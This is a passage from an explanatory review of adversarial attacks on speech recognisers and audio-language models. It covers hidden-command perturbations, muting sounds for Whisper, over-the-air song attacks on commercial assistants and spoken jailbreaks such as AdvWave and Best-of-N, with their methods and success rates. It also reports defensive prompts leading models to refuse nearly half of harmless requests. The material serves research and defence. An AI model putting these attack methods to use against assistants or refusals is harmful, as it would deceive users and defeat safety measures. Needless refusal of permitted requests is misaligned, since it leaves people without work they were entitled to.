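| Produce text at 50 characters a second | −18 dB | 13% |

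Silencing speech is the easiest attack because the attacker only has to suppress existing sounds. Carlini and Wagner think this partly explains why long recordings are easier to alter than short ones. A long recording contains more sounds, so the attacker can silence the unwanted ones and keep those that fit the target. The 50 slices in each second of audio allow up to 50 characters, so a very short clip can yield a long piece of text.

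Carlini and Wagner could also reduce the average level of the added noise for a chosen phrase to −38 dB. The CTC loss keeps rewarding changes that make an already correct letter more certain, which adds unnecessary noise, so they replaced it with a loss that stops rewarding a letter once it is the most probable one in its slice. However, the quieter examples reliably fool only a simple decoder that takes the most probable symbol in each slice. A decoder that compares several possible sequences often produces text that is close to the target but not identical.

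Even the standard examples fail when random noise is added, at levels too faint to disturb the transcription of normal speech. Carlini and Wagner could make an example that withstood such noise by allowing about 10 dB more distortion, roughly three times the amplitude, or one that withstood MP3 compression by allowing about 15 dB more, roughly six times the amplitude. None of their examples worked when played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a microphone, and they accepted that this limited the threat. They expected others to solve the problem, and *Imperio* (2019), an attack published the following year, did work over the air in rooms its inventors had not measured.

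### Hiding the change where people cannot hear it

A peak measurement is a poor guide to what a listener notices, because the recording may be almost silent between words, and a perturbation at a steady −31 dB can be the loudest sound there. In a later listening test, people reported background noise in Carlini and Wagner's examples 66 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for untouched recordings.

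Two groups improved on this by using auditory masking, in which a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. A 60 dB tone at 1,000 Hz raises the level at which other sounds around 1,000 Hz become audible, but has much less effect on sounds far from that pitch. MP3 compression uses the same effect. It calculates the threshold of hearing at each frequency, moment by moment, and discards detail below it. An attacker can do the same calculation and put the perturbation where MP3 would discard sound. The perturbation can then be strong during a loud vowel, as long as it almost vanishes in the pause that follows.

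Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, used this against Kaldi, an open-source recogniser popular with researchers. They concluded from a partial study of an Amazon Echo's software that the Echo also used Kaldi, but they attacked only their own copy of Kaldi and fed it audio files directly. Their method scales each gradient descent step by how much louder the perturbation can get at each frequency before it crosses the hearing threshold. It also searches for the timing at which the false words best fit the sounds of the host recording. In one setting, this search cut the share of target words that Kaldi got wrong from 64 to 36 per cent and made the perturbation quieter.

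Schönherr and colleagues let the perturbation exceed the calculated hearing threshold by a chosen allowance. Their headline success rate, 98 of 100 speech recordings, comes from a lenient allowance of 40 dB, which permits 100 times the threshold amplitude. It counts any recording that produced exactly the target text at some point within 5,000 steps. When the attack ran for a fixed 500 steps, smaller allowances led to more errors. Kaldi's word error rate, measured against the target text, was about 2 per cent with no hearing thresholds, 11 per cent at an allowance of 40 dB, 36 per cent at 20 dB and 138 per cent at zero. (The rate can pass 100 per cent because extra words count as errors.) Some attacks did succeed at zero allowance, given enough steps, but each step may add noise.

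In their listening tests, people couldn't understand the hidden text, but the results suggest that they could usually hear the change. In the first test, 22 people in a soundproof room typed out what they heard. They got 12.59 per cent of the words wrong in the original recordings and 12.61 per cent in the altered ones, and nobody picked up the hidden sentence. Even when the researchers played the perturbation alone, nobody recognised any speech in it. In the other test, listeners compared versions side by side and generally rated the original higher, although they clearly preferred perturbations made with hearing thresholds to those made without. Birdsong hid the changes best, and many listeners rated its altered versions about as highly as the original.

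Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, came closer to a change people could not hear. They attacked Lingvo, a recogniser from Google built on a single neural network, and split the work into two stages. They first found a small perturbation that produced the target sentence, much as Carlini and Wagner had. Then they dropped the limit on its peak and added a different penalty:

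penalty = average over frequencies of max(level of δ − masking threshold, 0)

This rule does not penalize sound below the threshold, however strong it is in absolute terms. The program regularly checked whether the recording still produced the target, and increased the penalty's weight if it did and reduced it if it didn't.

Lingvo transcribed all 1,000 altered recordings as exactly the intended sentence, but it transcribed only 58.6 per cent of the unaltered recordings without a mistake. When people heard one clip at a time, they reported noise in 23 per cent of the altered clips and 19 per cent of the clean ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This test is the closest to a real attack, because the victim has no original to compare with. When listeners heard both versions, they picked the clean one as more natural 66 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected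 from guessing.

In simulated rooms, though, these examples had a success rate of zero. Qin and colleagues also made stronger versions to survive an echo. These worked about half the time, but listeners reported noise in them in 83 per cent of answers.

### One sound for every recording

Each of these perturbations is made for a single recording, which the attacker must have in advance. This works for a doctored voice message but not for a live conversation. Carlini and Wagner had asked whether there were universal perturbations for speech, which would work on recordings they were not made for. Researchers soon found some. The simplest to use are short sounds added before the speech rather than over it.

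Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, made such a sound for OpenAI's Whisper. Whisper writes its transcript one token at a time and stops when it produces a special token that marks the end of the text. If that token comes first, the transcript is empty. The attack looks for one sound s that makes this as likely as possible for a whole collection of recordings x₁, x₂ and so on:

maximise the product over all j of P(first token is "end" | s followed by xⱼ)

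Raina and colleagues computed a 0.64-second sound for each of eight Whisper models, from the smallest, with 39 million parameters, to "medium", with 769 million. Each sound had a low limit on its amplitude and probably resembled static to a listener. They added it to the start of nearly 3,000 recordings that had not been used to compute it, and the models returned empty transcripts for between 97.8 and 99.7 per cent of them. On three other collections, including TED talks and BBC broadcasts, the rate was at least 92 per cent. The recordings that still produced text were mostly long, and Whisper left out many of their words.

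If the stranger's recording from the running example began with this sound, an assistant that depended on Whisper would have no transcript to summarise. Raina and colleagues were more concerned about moderation, because a platform that searches transcripts for hate speech would find nothing to flag. They also noted that people could use the sound to protect private conversations from automatic transcription.

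The sound works on the Whisper model it was made for but is unlikely to work on one the attacker has never seen, although a sound trained on several models at once can mute all of them. Its effect also depends on the task. When Raina and colleagues set the medium model to translate speech into English instead of transcribing it, the same sound muted only 10.5 per cent of French recordings and 50.7 per cent of German ones. They joined the sound to the recordings digitally, so the results don't show whether it would work when played in a room.

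Raina and Gales (2024), in *Controlling Whisper*, went on to change what Whisper does with the speech. A developer chooses between transcription and translation by giving Whisper a task token, which someone who supplies only sound can't touch. Raina and Gales looked for a sound that made Whisper translate even though its setting was to transcribe. They tried three strengths on French speech with the medium model:

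| Length of the sound | Amplitude limit | Average probability that the output was English |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 seconds | 0.02 | 42.9% |
| 0.64 seconds | 0.2 | 62.4% |
| 5.12 seconds | 2.0 | 98.2% |

For any given recording, the attack worked either completely or not at all, so the percentages are close to ordinary success rates. The strongest version would be hard to hide, because it lasts five seconds and its amplitude limit of 2 is 100 times that of the weakest. If full volume is 1, as is usual for audio samples, a limit of 2 doesn't restrict the attack.

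The English output was not always a good translation. On French speech, Whisper under attack translated almost as well as it did when set to translate. On Russian speech, 95.4 per cent of the output was English by the same measure, but the translations were much worse than Whisper's normal ones.

Newer work still focuses on Whisper and universal sounds. Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, looks at suppressing part of the output instead of all of it. *GhostPrefix* (2026) develops universal sounds that are placed at the start of a recording and do not have to be synchronised with the speech. *DUAP* (2026) uses 500 speech clips and the small Whisper model to compute a perturbation meant to spoil the transcript and make a speaker recognition system identify the wrong person. It also tests whether the attack transfers to recognisers from the Chinese companies Tencent, Alibaba and iFlytek.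 It counts an attack on a transcript as successful if the character errors amount to at least half the length of the original text, a much lower standard than in the work of 2018 and 2019. Errors on that scale would ruin a set of captions but would not make an assistant carry out a command chosen by the attacker.

### Why more training data has not removed the weakness

Whisper was trained on a far larger and more varied collection of speech than earlier recognisers, and it handles accents, languages and background noise much better. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reviews the earlier attacks and finds that this robustness does not automatically extend to noise added by an attacker, and that Whisper remains highly vulnerable to it.

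A simplified calculation shows why an attacker's noise can affect a recogniser far more than ordinary noise of the same loudness. Take one second of sound at 16,000 samples a second, and suppose that increasing any sample by a small amount ε changes the recogniser's output by gε, raising it for some samples and lowering it for others. Ordinary noise moves the samples in random directions, so most of the effects cancel, leaving a typical total of √16,000 × gε, or about 126gε. An attacker who knows the gradient can move every sample in the direction that raises the output, for a total of 16,000gε, which is about 126 times as large.

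Carlini and Wagner found that a single step along the gradient could garble DeepSpeech's transcript but not produce a chosen phrase, because the gradient changes as the audio changes. Their attack therefore takes thousands of small steps and recalculates the gradient at each one.

Training on noisy recordings makes a model less sensitive to the kinds of noise in those recordings. But an attacker's sound would almost never occur by chance, so even an enormous collection is unlikely to contain anything like it. When Raina and colleagues replaced their muting sound with a random one, Whisper transcribed the speech as if nothing had been added. The end-of-text token may be especially vulnerable because it corresponds to no real sound, and ordinary speech gives the model little opportunity to learn which sounds should not trigger it.

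More training data seems to help models resist the attack a little. When Raina and colleagues made the muting sound shorter or quieter, it lost its effect sooner on the larger models and on the multilingual ones. They suggest this may be because these models were trained on more data, which made it harder to find a sound that worked on every recording. But at the full 0.64 seconds the difference almost disappeared, with success rates of 99.6 per cent on the smallest multilingual model and 97.8 per cent on the medium one.

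Greater ability can also give an attacker more to exploit. A sound can switch a recogniser from transcribing to translating only if the recogniser can translate. Raina and Gales left the smaller Whisper models out of their experiment on this attack because those models translate too poorly for it to achieve much.

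## Do altered sounds still work when played through a loudspeaker?

Altered sounds can still work through a loudspeaker if the attacker prepares them for playback, but this usually makes the alterations easier to hear. Without that preparation, a recording may work only when the file is fed directly to the model, as was the case with Carlini and Wagner's recordings.

### What a room does to a sound

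When a loudspeaker plays a click, the microphone picks it up many times over. The first copy comes straight across the room. Others bounce off the walls, the ceiling and the furniture, and arrive later and weaker. Engineers call the full record of these copies, with the delay and strength of each, the room impulse response. It also predicts what the room will do to any other sound, because every sample of a recording acts like a tiny click with its own echoes:

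recorded sound(t) = h₀·x(t) + h₁·x(t − 1) + h₂·x(t − 2) + … + noise

Here x is the sound that the loudspeaker plays, and hₖ is the strength of the copy that arrives k samples late.

In a hypothetical room, a single echo is 0.6 times as strong as the direct sound and travels 3.43 metres farther. Sound travels about 343 metres a second, so the echo arrives 10 milliseconds late. A 1,000 Hz tone completes exactly ten cycles in that time, so the echo's peaks line up with those of the direct sound, and the microphone records the tone at 1.6 times its direct strength. A 1,050 Hz tone completes ten and a half cycles, so peaks meet troughs and the microphone records it at only 0.4 times its direct strength. Moving the loudspeaker so that the echo travels another 17 centimetres lowers the 1,000 Hz tone to 0.4 and raises the 1,050 Hz tone to about 1.6.

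People barely notice how a room changes speech, and speech recognisers can still recognise the words because the sounds of a word are spread over many frequencies. An adversarial perturbation is more easily disrupted because it consists of thousands of small changes that have to push the recogniser in the same direction, and the room alters the strength and timing of all of them.

The attacker also can't know how the loudspeaker will change the sound or whether other people will be talking. Small loudspeakers reproduce low frequencies poorly and distort at high volume. The recogniser cuts the sound into short slices, and the perturbation may fall differently across them because the attacker can't know when the device will start recording.

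### Computing one sound for many rooms

An attacker who can't measure the victim's room can simulate many rooms and look for a sound that works in most of them. This method is called expectation over transformation. In place of the loss for one recording, the attacker minimises an average:

minimise the average over T of loss(T(x + δ), t), while keeping δ small

As before, x is the host recording, δ is the perturbation and t is the target text. T is a randomly chosen distortion, which might combine one room's echoes with a delay and some background noise. At each step, the attacker draws a batch of distortions, calculates the gradient for each one and uses the average to update δ.

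If raising one sample lowers the loss by 3 in room A but raises it by 3 in room B, the average change is zero, so the calculation leaves that sample unchanged. If raising another sample lowers the loss by 1 in both rooms, the calculation raises it. Averaging therefore favors weaker effects that work in every room over stronger ones that depend on one room's echoes.

When the room weakens a perturbation's effect, the attacker needs a larger perturbation. In the one-echo room, the attacker has to play a tone at 2.5 times the amplitude, or 8 dB louder, to ensure that it arrives at least as strong as it would without the echo, wherever the loudspeaker stands. A longer sound also helps, because the attacker can change more samples and has time to repeat a command in case the room garbles one copy.

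Qin and colleagues' listeners reported noise far more often in recordings designed to work despite echo than in those designed to be used as files. The changes were less noticeable in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018), an early attack that simulated playback and recording. In a survey with 25 people per recording, 32 per cent noticed something abnormal about one of the six altered clips. For five of the clips, only one or two people identified the hidden phrase, even though they knew to listen for it and had a list to choose from. However, *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, 2026) still describes attacks of this kind as typically detectable by ear.

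### Songs that gave orders to smart speakers

CommanderSong, a 2018 attack, hid voice commands in songs. The researchers had white-box access to Kaldi, the open-source recogniser that Schönherr and colleagues also attacked. When computing the altered songs, they added random noise to imitate noise from the equipment but did not simulate echoes. In a meeting room, they played two altered songs to an iPhone 6S from 1.5 metres away and passed the phone's recordings to Kaldi. The songs' success rates were 90 and 96 per cent with a good portable loudspeaker, but one song's rate fell to 60 per cent with a laptop.

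The researchers had to alter the songs much more for the commands to work through a loudspeaker. When they fed the same two commands to Kaldi as files, the perturbation had about 3 per cent of the song's power, compared with about 70 per cent in the versions for playback. Listeners still couldn't make out any words of the command, and many blamed the noise on a poor loudspeaker or radio.

That test did not include any commercial assistants. *Devil’s Whisper* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) later attacked four of them without access to their models. An attacker without that access can repeatedly send a recording to a recogniser and adjust it based on the scores returned, but this is slow. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) lists two such attacks that needed about 300,000 queries each.

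Devil's Whisper used about 1,500 queries to build a model of its target. The researchers assumed that each assistant used much the same recogniser as the transcription service its maker sold to developers. They sent the service synthetic speech of the commands at various speeds and noise levels, and trained a small recogniser to imitate its output. They then altered songs using this small recogniser and a large open one in turn, periodically checking whether the service had started to transcribe the command. Attacks made with the large recogniser alone worked against the targets for only 26 per cent of the commands on average, compared with 98 per cent for attacks made with both.

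They tried ten commands on each target:

| Cloud service | Commands that worked as files | Device | Commands that worked over the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Speech-to-Text | 10 | Google Assistant on a phone | 10 |
| Google Speech-to-Text | 10 | Google Home Mini | 9 |
| Microsoft Bing Speech | 10 | Cortana on a phone | 10 |
| Amazon Transcribe | 4 | Amazon Echo | 10 |
| IBM Speech to Text | 10 | None (a phone recorded the song for the service) | 10 |

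The commands included "Echo, open my door" and "Okay Google, navigate to my home". The last column counts a command as a success if the device carried it out at least twice in up to 30 plays. Even a song that worked on only one play in 18 would have an even chance of passing that test. For 38 of the 50 commands, though, the song worked on more than a third of its plays.

In a separate comparison, eight of these songs worked in 46 of 80 plays with the loudspeaker 5 to 15 centimetres from the device. The same commands in a plain synthetic voice worked all 80 times, and CommanderSong's method never worked. The greatest distances at which Chen, Yuan and colleagues report a song working are 2 metres for "Echo, turn off the light" and 50 centimetres for "Hey Cortana, open the website", with the sound played at roughly the volume of conversation or music in a living room.

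None of the online listeners recognised more than half the words of a command on first hearing, but most noticed that something was wrong. Only 17.5 per cent took the clips for normal music, while 66.4 per cent heard noise and 16.1 per cent thought somebody was talking.

Some of the songs also fooled Apple's Siri in January 2019, but they stopped working in July that year, so an attacker may have to start again when a company changes its software.

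### Noise from a laptop, heard by an audio-language model

These attacks targeted speech recognisers. In *Attacker’s Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026) tried the same idea with white-box access to Qwen2-Audio, an open audio-language model.

One targeted attack used a burst of noise on its own, not added to a recording, to try to make the model write one of three texts: "Hey Qwen", or the same greeting followed by an order to delete calendar events or to send money. The model received no written request with the noise. When the noise was supplied as a file, the model wrote the exact text in ten out of ten outputs for all 12 combinations of text, length and loudness. The quietest noise lasted two or four seconds and never exceeded 1 per cent of full amplitude.

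For the physical test, an HP Chromebook played the noise and an iPhone 15 recorded it, and the researchers fed the recording to the model. They compared noises that they had computed with different simulated distortions:

| Distortions simulated during the calculation | Outputs with the target text |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 10 |
| Random shifts in time | 0 of 10 |
| Time shifts and background noise | 0 of 10 |
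| Time shifts and missing frequency bands | 7 of 10 |
| All three | 10 of 10 |

The missing bands made the difference. At each step of the calculation, the software deleted a random selection of frequencies from the noise, a technique known as SpecAugment. It didn't simulate echoes, but echoes, laptop loudspeakers and phone microphones all weaken some frequencies and spare others, so a noise that doesn't rely on any particular frequency should be more likely to work despite all three. The researchers didn't test missing bands without time shifts, so the table doesn't show how much the shifts contribute.

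The ten outputs came from running the model with ten random seeds, not from playing the noise ten times. The result shows that Qwen2-Audio reliably misinterpreted what the phone had recorded, but not how often the attack would work from elsewhere in the room. Sadasivan and colleagues don't give the distance between the laptop and the phone. The noise they played lasted four seconds and could reach 10 per cent of full amplitude, ten times the limit for the quietest file. They don't report whether a quieter noise would still have worked when played aloud.

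The experiment also did not show that a model that writes "send money" would send it, because the model had no calendar or bank account to act on. The researchers acknowledge that a real assistant might have a separate wake-word detector and ask for a password before a payment. When they tried the weaker precaution of telling the model to ignore background noise, it still wrote "Hey Qwen" every time.

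Their other attack tries to spoil the model's understanding of whatever the user is saying. The calculation pushes the encoder's description of speech plus noise as far as it can from its description of the speech alone. It leaves out the language model, which makes it much faster. The team computed this noise on 100 short speech clips and tested it on 2,000, comparing it with random noise of similar strength:

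| Noise added to the file | Word error rate against the clean transcript | Outputs counted as spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Random, quiet | 21% | 5.65% |
| Crafted, quiet | 28% | 15.45% |
| Random, loud | 21% | 17.15% |
| Crafted, loud | 55% | 62.75% |

Perplexity measures how improbable an output's words are according to the model, and a value of 1 means the model gave every word a probability of 1. An output counts as spoiled if its perplexity is higher than that of 99 per cent of the outputs on clean speech. The quiet version had little more effect than ordinary noise would.

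When the Chromebook played the loud noise along with 25 speech clips, average perplexity rose to about 14, compared with 3 for random noise and 1 for clean speech. Individual results varied so widely that a few very bad transcripts may account for much of the increase. In one example from Sadasivan and colleagues, a sentence about a man knocked off a sledge was transcribed as one about a bed and an apartment door.

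The targeted attack was easy to disrupt once it had been played aloud and recorded on an iPhone. When the researchers raised or lowered the sampling rate by a fifth, the original file still worked every time, but the recording never did. Noise reduction also stopped the recording at full strength, though not at milder settings. EnCodec, a neural network that compresses sound, stopped it at every level they tried. The attack was not designed to survive any of this processing, but the researchers expect that an attacker who knew about it could account for it when computing the altered sound, as they had done for time shifts.

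### Gemini, Alexa and Doubao

In *Hearing Without Noticing?*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) returned to commercial assistants, testing Google's Gemini, Amazon's Alexa and ByteDance's Doubao without access to the models' parameters. They argue that people can hear a sound without paying attention to it, so an attacker needn't keep the perturbation as quiet as possible. Dense electronic music can cover a much larger perturbation than soft piano music, which exposes even a small one. Their method searches for the stretch of music that best masks the command, then penalises sudden peaks in the perturbation because these would catch a listener's attention.

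In their slides for ICML, a machine learning conference, they report a 100 per cent success rate when the sounds are played through a loudspeaker. In their tests, two earlier attacks, Occam and KENKU, reached 77.78 and 100 per cent. On these numbers, the new attack improves on KENKU only in concealment.

The slides don't state how many commands the team played, from what distance, how many times it tried each one or what counted as success. Occam's figure of seven ninths would fit a test as small as three commands on each of three assistants. If the new attack's perfect score also rests on nine tests, it is weaker evidence than it looks, because an attack that works 72 per cent of the time would pass every test in about one of every 20 sets of nine.

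The evidence on listeners is somewhat better. The abstract of *Hearing Without Noticing?* reports a study of 200 participants in which 55.6 per cent took the played recordings for harmless audio, over 20 per cent better than existing methods. Only 10.37 per cent detected speech, compared with more than 43 per cent for a baseline. These percentages probably count answers to individual clips, because neither 55.6 nor 10.37 per cent of 200 is a whole number of people. Detecting speech is easier than understanding the command, and someone who hears a mumble in a song may not connect it with the assistant.

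### What carries over from a file to a living room

Feeding a model an altered sound as a file tests whether the sound can fool it at all. This is realistic when the victim uploads a stranger's recording, and Chen and colleagues tested AudioHijack this way. It doesn't show whether the sound would still work through a loudspeaker. In Sadasivan's experiment, with no simulated distortions, the same kind of noise succeeded ten times out of ten as a file but never when played through the laptop.

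Tests on cloud services show that an attacker can succeed without the model's parameters, but results on a service may not match those on the related product. In Devil's Whisper, six of the ten commands failed on Amazon Transcribe, but all ten worked on the Echo. The researchers found that Transcribe failed to recognise even some plain synthetic commands, so the failures may just have reflected poorer recognition. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* reports the opposite pattern, with 100 per cent success on cloud services and an average of 52 per cent on physical devices, although it used a different version of its attack for each.

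Google and Microsoft disagreed about how serious *EvilHarmony* was, a successful attack on cloud services that hides commands in audio such as a debate between two people. Google rated its impact as high and paid the researchers who reported it $5,000, while Microsoft assessed it as low severity.

Some tests, such as those in CommanderSong and the Qwen2-Audio experiment, play a sound to a phone in a real room and pass the recording to a model. These tests leave out the assistant's wake-word detector and any noise suppression that a finished product applies before the model receives the sound. Only tests on complete devices include those steps. The best documented ones here are the Devil's Whisper tests of 2019, but the software on the tested products has since changed.

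## Can speech make a model answer requests it would refuse in text?

In a spoken jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who can rarely make an audio-language model answer a forbidden request just by reading it aloud. Most of these attacks also change the wording, the voice or the recording, and many need a lot of tries.

### Why a refusal may not carry over

Developers usually build a speech model by taking a text model that has learned to refuse from written examples, attaching an encoder and an adapter, and training the system to respond to speech. This process doesn't guarantee that a spoken request produces the same activations in the model as the written one. If the activations are similar but not identical, they may be close enough for the model to answer the request but too different to trigger a refusal.

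Developers can train a model so that its answers to speech move closer to the answers the same words would get in text. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an open model, DiVA, that was trained this way. This training should carry over the text model's refusals, but also its weaknesses.

Speech also conveys things that written training examples can't cover, such as accent and mood. Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Now You Hear Me* that models have picked up human social habits and comply more readily with a voice that sounds confident or warm. A simpler explanation is that any unfamiliar sound can keep a model from refusing. This explanation fits the results of Hughes and colleagues better, because they also got forbidden answers with changes that have no social meaning, such as background noise.

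A jailbreak that depends on tone of voice can't work in a cascade, but one that depends on wording can if the speech recogniser transcribes it correctly.

### What an attacker can change

The simplest attacks change only the wording. The attacker may read out a jailbreak written for a text model, present the request as part of a story or role-play, or hide it among harmless tasks. Other attacks keep the meaning but change qualities of the voice, such as accent, emotion, apparent age or speed.

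An attacker can also edit the waveform, for example by shifting the pitch, adding noise or compressing the file. With white-box access, the attacker can instead compute a perturbation, as in the attacks on speech recognisers. Here the perturbation is meant to make the model begin a forbidden answer rather than produce a false transcript.

Some white-box attacks first choose target audio tokens or encoder outputs, then look for a sound that produces them. *AdvWave* (Kang, Xu and Li, 2024) uses this approach against models with a codebook, which prevents gradients from being calculated back to the sound. It first searches for a sequence of audio tokens that makes the forbidden answer likely. It then shapes a short noise so that the encoder's output for each slice moves closer to the chosen codebook entry than to any other. Gradients work for this second step because the distance to an entry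 changes smoothly, even though the choice of nearest entry does not. A further penalty makes the noise resemble an everyday sound such as a car horn.

Kang and colleagues tested 520 harmful requests on three open models from 2023 and 2024. A language model judged the answers:

| Model | Plain speech | With the computed noise |
|---|---|---|
| SpeechGPT | 5.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 1.5% | 88.4% |
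| Llama-Omni | 52.3% | 75.1% |

Llama-Omni answered half the requests without any attack. A cruder scoring method, which only checked for refusal phrases, gave an answer rate of 92.8 per cent for plain speech.

### Ten models and the same hundred requests

These rates are hard to compare with those of other attacks, because researchers use different models, requests and numbers of tries. In their ten-model study, published in May 2026, Feng and colleagues ran several attacks under the same conditions. They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench, a collection written for text models, and gave the models only the audio. A language model judged the answers, and its verdicts agreed closely with those of human annotators on a sample.

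The researchers repeated every attack against two defences. One was VoiceShield, a guard model based on Whisper that checks a recording before the main model receives it. The other was a defensive prompt, an added instruction to refuse harmful spoken requests and answer harmless ones normally.

| Attack | No defence | Guard model | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain speech | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
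| Text jailbreak read aloud | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Request inside a role-play | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Request among harmless tasks | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Best of 20 signal edits | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Best of 20 speaking styles | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Average of the six rows | 24.5% | 16.5% | 6.4% |
| *Harmless requests refused* | *17.1%* | *30.7%* | *46.1%* |

The role-play succeeded on 37.6 per cent of requests with one try each, which is impressive next to the 45.8 per cent for the best of 20 speaking styles. It also took only about 12 seconds per request from preparation to verdict, compared with 75 seconds for the search through speaking styles.

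With 20 tries each, the search that changed the speaking style worked about twice as well as the one that edited the signal. But the style search also translated requests. Only 283 of its 2,000 recordings were in English, and the rest were in nine other languages. Some of its success may therefore come from models refusing less reliably in languages such as Korean or Portuguese, which an attacker could also exploit in text.

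The averages combine results from models that behaved very differently. Voxtral Small, from Mistral, answered 86 per cent of the requests inside a role-play. Audio Flamingo 3, from Nvidia, answered 22 per cent in plain speech, only 5 per cent inside a role-play and 62 per cent after signal edits. Qwen3-Omni showed the opposite weakness, answering 45 per cent inside a role-play and 1 per cent after signal edits. A developer who tested only one kind of attack could easily misjudge how safe a model is.

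Both defences made the models less useful. The guard stopped nearly all the text jailbreaks read aloud but had almost no effect on the search through speaking styles. Poor coverage of languages other than English might explain part of this, though the experiment didn't test languages separately. On average, the defensive prompt worked against every kind of attack, but it also made the models refuse almost half the harmless requests. Voxtral Small's refusals of harmless requests rose from one in 100 to 51 in 100. Some of JailbreakBench's harmless requests touch on sensitive subjects, so the models would probably refuse fewer everyday questions.

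In a few cases, attacks even succeeded more often with the prompt. The style search's success rate rose from 12 to 22 per cent on the smaller of two MOSS-Audio models, and the success rate of requests hidden among harmless tasks rose from 39 to 50 per cent on Voxtral Small.

### Accents and emotions

A single change of voice may not make a model much more likely to comply. Hughes and colleagues tried different accents and tones on Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, and none raised the attack success rate by more than about 5 percentage points. Results on DiVA varied more. Single edits to speed, pitch, volume or background sound also raised the success rate by at most about 5 points.

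Other studies have found larger effects from accent and emotion, according to the review by Feng and colleagues. *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2025) reports that attacks succeeded more often with synthetic non-native accents than with native ones. *Emotional Damage* (2026), an earlier study by some of the researchers behind the ten-model comparison, found higher success rates when the voice expressed moderate emotion. If a model's refusals depend on accent, it also treats ordinary users differently because of how they speak.

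The benchmark JALMBench (2026) mainly tests whether refusals learned on text hold when a synthetic voice reads written jailbreaks aloud. Jailbreak-AudioBench (2025) also varies features such as tone and accent. Such tests still rely heavily on synthetic voices, and Feng and colleagues warn that their own recordings may not represent natural accents or spontaneous speech.

### What repeated tries add

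If a model answers a harmful request on 2 per cent of independent tries, an attacker who tries 100 times has about an 87 per cent chance of getting an answer at least once. A test with only one try would usually record a refusal.

Real tries are not independent in this way, because some requests are much harder to get answered than others. If 100 requests each have a 2 per cent chance of success per try, about 87 will have succeeded at least once after 100 tries each. If ten have a 20 per cent chance and the other 90 have none, the average is still 2 per cent, but only those ten can ever succeed.

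The ten-model comparison shows the same effect. With a 7.1 per cent chance on every try, 20 independent tries would succeed for 77 per cent of requests. The search through speaking styles reached 45.8 per cent. (This is a rough check, since 7.1 per cent is the rate for the plain English voice and other voices may do better or worse.)

Hughes and colleagues' Best-of-N attack keeps sending randomly changed versions of a request until the model gives a harmful answer or the tries run out. For speech, people recorded 159 harmful requests, and software applied random combinations of changes to speed, pitch, volume and background sound. Within 7,200 tries per request, the attack succeeded for 59 per cent of requests on Gemini 1.5 Pro, 71 per cent on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 71 per cent on GPT-4o's voice interface and 87 per cent on DiVA.

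The researchers checked the apparent successes by hand and counted an answer as successful if it gave any relevant harmful information, even if incomplete. They switched off Gemini's optional safety filter, as an attacker could. They tested commercial models from 2024 through developer interfaces.

Across text, images and sound, the success rate followed roughly the same curve:

−log(success rate) = a · N^(−b)

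N is the number of tries, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the kind of input. For GPT-4o in text, the success rate was 49 per cent after 100 tries, 74 per cent after 1,000 and 89 per cent after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in tries divided the left-hand side by about 2.4. If all requests had been equally difficult and the tries independent, the rate after 1,000 tries would have been 99.9 per cent. A developer who can't run thousands of tries can use the curve to forecast the success rate from a smaller number. For speech, forecasts from the first 1,000 tries differed from the measured rate at 7,200 by 2.5 percentage points on average.

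Much of the attack's success comes from chance. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so a model can refuse a recording once and answer it the next time. The researchers took recordings that had worked on Gemini 1.5 Flash and sent each one another 200 times. The recordings got a harmful answer about 15 per cent of the time on average, but the median was about 2 per cent.

But with 500 tries each, edited recordings succeeded three times as often as the unedited recording on GPT-4o's voice interface and 4.75 times as often on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The edits matter even more in the ten-model comparison. Feng and colleagues made the models always choose the most probable token, so sending the same file 20 times would have produced nearly the same answer every time.

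Small changes made the successful recordings fail much more often. Adding a spoken "please" and "thanks" reduced the average success rate on repeated tries from about 15 to 2.5 per cent, and speeding up the speech by a tenth before applying the same edits reduced it about tenfold. None of 480 random combinations of edits worked on more than 4 per cent of the requests. An attacker therefore has to search again for each new request, and the provider could notice thousands of similar recordings from one account.

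When Hughes and colleagues added a spoken opening designed to weaken refusals, their attack on Gemini 1.5 Pro needed 31 tries to match the success rate it had reached after 6,000 without the opening.

### The same requests in speech and in text

Hughes and colleagues also ran Best-of-N on written requests, with changes such as random capital letters and scrambled words. After 7,200 tries, the success rates were:

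| Model | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 71% |

Gemini was more vulnerable to attacks in speech than in text, while GPT-4o was more vulnerable in text. The comparison between speech and text isn't exact, because changing the pitch of a voice and scrambling a word are different kinds of edit. GPT-4o's voice interface may also filter out sounds other than speech, which would weaken some of the audio edits. Because of rate limits, some of the audio tests on GPT-4o used only 74 of the 159 requests.

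Yu and colleagues made a closer comparison by keeping the words the same. They used DeepInception, an existing text jailbreak that hides a request inside several layers of story. They gave it to the models in writing, in a neutral synthetic voice and in five speaking styles, such as commanding or friendly. On a set of 520 requests, the success rates were:

| Model | Text | Neutral voice | Best of five styles |
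|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 44% | 48% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 86% | 84% | 89% |
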